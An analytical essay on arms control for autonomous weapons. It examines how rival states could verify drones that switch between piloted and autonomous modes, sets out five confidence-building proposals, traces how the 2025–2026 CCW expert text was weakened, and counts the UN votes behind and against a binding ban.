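Openness can slow the competition only if rival governments believe what they are told. If a minister says his army has only 200 drones that can choose targets, a rival knows he would say the same if the army had 20,000. He would be more convincing if he let foreign officers visit the units.

The statement also must not expose a weakness. This condition is hard to meet, because a government that corrects an exaggerated fear admits to having less than its rival thinks. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. The flights would probably have calmed Washington by showing how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had, but Khrushchev wanted to hide the shortage.

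For openness to slow the competition, the rival also has to be open. Under the Vienna Document, European and North American states tell each other about large military exercises and explain unusual troop movements when asked. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia didn't explain them, and invaded about two weeks later. Russia's failure to answer gave Ukraine some warning, but a government that keeps disclosing its forces to a rival that won't do the same is mostly helping the rival.

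### What inspectors would have to see

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that they show the other side how to win a war. Suppose we measure openness from 0 to 10. Inspectors need at least 6 to detect cheating, but the inspected state feels safe only up to 4. No level satisfies both, so the two states keep arming even if each would prefer a limit. If the inspected state could tolerate 7, any level from 6 to 7 would work for both.

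After the 1991 war, UN inspectors looking for hidden weapons in Iraq needed access to sites that also mattered to Saddam Hussein's personal security. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on him, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of his security organisations. He had few banned weapons left to hide, but his fear of inspectors had some basis.

With autonomous drones the two thresholds are probably far apart. To learn how a crew has set its drone, an inspector has to examine the software, including what the drone recognises and how close a match it needs before it attacks. The inspector would also have to keep coming back, because the setting is easy to change. Anyone who knows these details can design a decoy.

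Türkiye has already refused this kind of access. Before the CCW experts adopted their report in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

A limit on something visible, such as the total number of armed drones, would be much easier to check. But it would also cover drones that people steer all the way to the target, and armies that depend on those are unlikely to accept it.

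### Five proposals and one drone

Some proposals would require less than full inspection. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, steps that reduce mistrust without necessarily limiting any weapon. A good way to test them is to apply them to a drone whose crew can switch in seconds between letting the pilot choose each target and letting the software choose.

**Publishing weapons reviews.** Many states have a legal duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but they don't have to publish the result. A published review of the drone could state which targets, places and conditions the autonomous mode is approved for. Outsiders couldn't check whether crews kept to these limits, but a parliament or a worried officer could cite them. A useful review would also give error rates, which an enemy would want to know. The CCW experts' draft of December 2025 only encouraged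 a voluntary exchange of "relevant practices", with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets (GGE on LAWS).

**Notifying deployments.** A government would tell its neighbours when it sends autonomous weapons to a border or a base. If its drones had both a piloted and an autonomous mode, it could truthfully report sending piloted drones and switch them to autonomous mode later. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with a similar problem by counting every missile of a type that its owner had tested with several warheads as if it carried several, whatever was inside. A notification could likewise cover every drone of a type that has an autonomous mode. This fits the CCW experts' definition, which depends on what a weapon can do. But new software can add an autonomous mode to drones that an army already has, so the notification might have to cover almost every drone with a camera.

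*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggests marking autonomous craft. An uncrewed patrol boat might carry a special light or broadcast a signal, so that a foreign captain would know not to expect a human reaction. The idea suits boats and large aircraft in peacetime, but an attack drone's owner doesn't want anyone to notice it. The mark also wouldn't change when the crew changed a craft's level of autonomy. Marking could even make an attack more likely, since a captain may be more willing to shoot at a boat if he knows nobody is on board.

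**An agreement on incidents.** The same paper proposes rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss complaints. An incident in December 2016 shows the need for such rules. A Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later after a diplomatic quarrel.

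Drones that can switch between human and autonomous control are less of a problem for this kind of agreement. If the rule is to stay 500 metres from a foreign warship, a drone that comes closer has broken it whether a person or software was steering, so nobody has to inspect its software. But such an agreement helps only states that want to avoid a fight. It could reduce tension in the Taiwan Strait, but it would not affect the fighting in Zaporizhzhia.

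**Sealing a record of each attack.** Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It would work roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the order to attack and who gave it.
2. The army's computer calculates a short code from the file, known as a hash, and sends only the code to an international body. Changing anything in the file would change the code.
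3. If someone later accuses the army over that attack, it hands over the file. Inspectors calculate the code again, and if the two match, nobody has altered the file since.

This is the only one of the five that could reveal which mode the crew used in a particular attack. In the piloted mode, the file contains a picture of the target and an order to strike it, which would be missing in the autonomous mode unless somebody faked them. A matching code shows that nobody changed the file after sealing it, but the record could have been false from the start. The record would also look perfect if an operator simply approved whatever the software suggested.

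Checking more than the occasional accusation raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again. Suppose nobody has falsified the records and inspectors open 20 of them at random. If a tenth of the attacks were autonomous, the inspectors have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were, the chance falls to 18%, and they would need to open about 300 records to raise it to 95%. An enemy could learn a lot about how the army fights from 300 films of attacks. Waiting a few years before opening the records would help, because drone tactics go out of date quickly.

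### What the experts cut in September

Hardly any of this is in the CCW text. The December 2025 draft would have had states investigate incidents through "internal mechanisms", which gives outsiders no right to see anything. The closest the text came to sealed records was a later requirement that an autonomous weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This was in the July draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but it was removed by the end of the final session.

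| Subject | In earlier drafts | What happened by the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required | The final text omits them |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | The final text omits it |
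| Design and development | Covered | The final text omits them |
| Applicable law | International law in general | Only international humanitarian law |

The last four rows are based on Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening the text. The chair explained the first cut in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted it.

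Some objections were technical. One delegation pointed out that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon needs to be only predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment (United Nations). That is a reason to define the words, but the experts dropped them instead.

Three weeks later the Washington Post reported a more serious cut. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays the same report but says the provision covered only certain targets. The Post cited documents and three people familiar with the talks, one of whom called the editing "death by a thousand small cuts". American and Russian diplomats had worked behind closed doors for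 about 15 hours, each side with about ten lawyers.

The narrower version is more plausible. If a person had to review every target before the strike, the weapon wouldn't be autonomous under the experts' own definition, so a general requirement would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons. The December draft asks only for a human "assessment of legal obligations", particularly about the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Either someone added a check on targets in 2026, or the newspaper's sources described that clause in stronger terms than the draft uses. Human Rights Watch doesn't mention a check on targets being removed, and notes that the final report still affirms the need for human control and judgment.

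There is much better evidence that a few powerful states weakened the text. In another United Nations transcript, Austria complained the following week of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment in particular. According to Le Poidevin, two diplomats said that the United States had formally approached at least six countries about the draft, though one of the diplomats took this as a sign that Washington wanted an agreement.

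### What the conference decided in November

Before the CCW review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort did not succeed. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Russian objections to the rules of procedure made the organisers cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)).

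The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

He has a point, but this mandate is stronger than the last review conference's because it specifies an instrument and a date. In 2021 the members agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" in ten days of meetings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). However, any of the 128 members can still block the result in 2028.

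### The arguments for and against binding rules

Supporters of a treaty think national policies are too loose and too varied. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law, and said another round of discussion wouldn't settle anything.

The ICRC makes the most specific case. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would get them. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops but may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon finds it. A rule like this would forbid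 sending an autonomous drone to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, even if the army sometimes filled up there.

Russia told the same September meeting that existing law applies in full and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm to civilians. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument and doesn't want "control" to mean constant direct control at every stage. The United States prefers national guidelines, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

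Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law applies to these weapons, and the ICRC agrees. The disagreement is about whether its general rules are precise enough. If a state decides for itself what human control means and keeps its reviews secret, its rivals can't tell whether its weapons are under human control. That uncertainty makes an arms race much harder to calm, even if it matters little for lawful use.

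Other critics say the talks cover too little. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls their scope "very narrow" because they leave out decision-support systems (Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026)). A strict treaty on autonomous weapons might push armies towards these systems, with an operator approving each target in a second or two.

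### Counting the supporters

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that support a binding instrument in general and 76 that are willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of the 76 are CCW members, and they make up a majority of its membership. But the 76 endorsed versions from before the September cuts, so some might be less keen on the final one.

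The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but no state can veto its resolutions. Its First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | American vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
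| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC. The total has barely moved in four years, and the most important change was in the American vote. The early resolutions were easier to support. For example, the first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

Two other votes in 2025 show that governments are more willing to discuss a rule than to accept one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 votes to 5 for informal exchanges on military AI. A resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems passed by only 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. They may have disliked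 other parts of the text, but they evidently prefer to make that promise voluntarily rather than have the Assembly demand it.

Impatient supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would be quicker and the treaty would probably be stricter, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those earlier treaties. A weaker treaty might not attract them either. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign even a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026.

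### Would a ban make governments less candid?

The United States can list Phalanx as an autonomous weapon because no rule forbids the weapon. If a treaty banned some autonomous weapons, a member that used a banned one would have a strong reason to deny it, since admitting it would mean admitting a breach. The two-mode drone makes that denial easy.

Other bans have a mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. India had long denied having chemical weapons, but declared a stockpile in 1997 after joining the convention that bans them. That treaty has inspectors and gave members time to destroy what they declared, so India could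 admit to the weapons without being in breach.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could offer the same bargain to states that possess them. Each state would declare its drones and remove the forbidden mode by a set date. The bargain is much harder to offer to states that have used the weapons, because a government that admits to an autonomous attack on people can't undo the attack by deleting software.

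Governments might also rename their weapons instead of hiding them. Gulf News reports that France bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but permits "partially autonomous" ones. The French distinction may be sincere, but under a binding ban every defence ministry would want a category like "partially autonomous".

A ban can make states more likely to announce that they want a forbidden weapon, because they can leave the treaty openly. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban over Russian threats (Al-Monitor, 2026). That treaty requires six months' notice, so their neighbours learned of the change before any new mines were laid. With autonomous weapons, rivals would learn more from even a short notice period than they have from any government so far. This depends on states preferring to leave the treaty rather than cheat, and it is much easier to cheat by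 changing a software setting than by laying a minefield.
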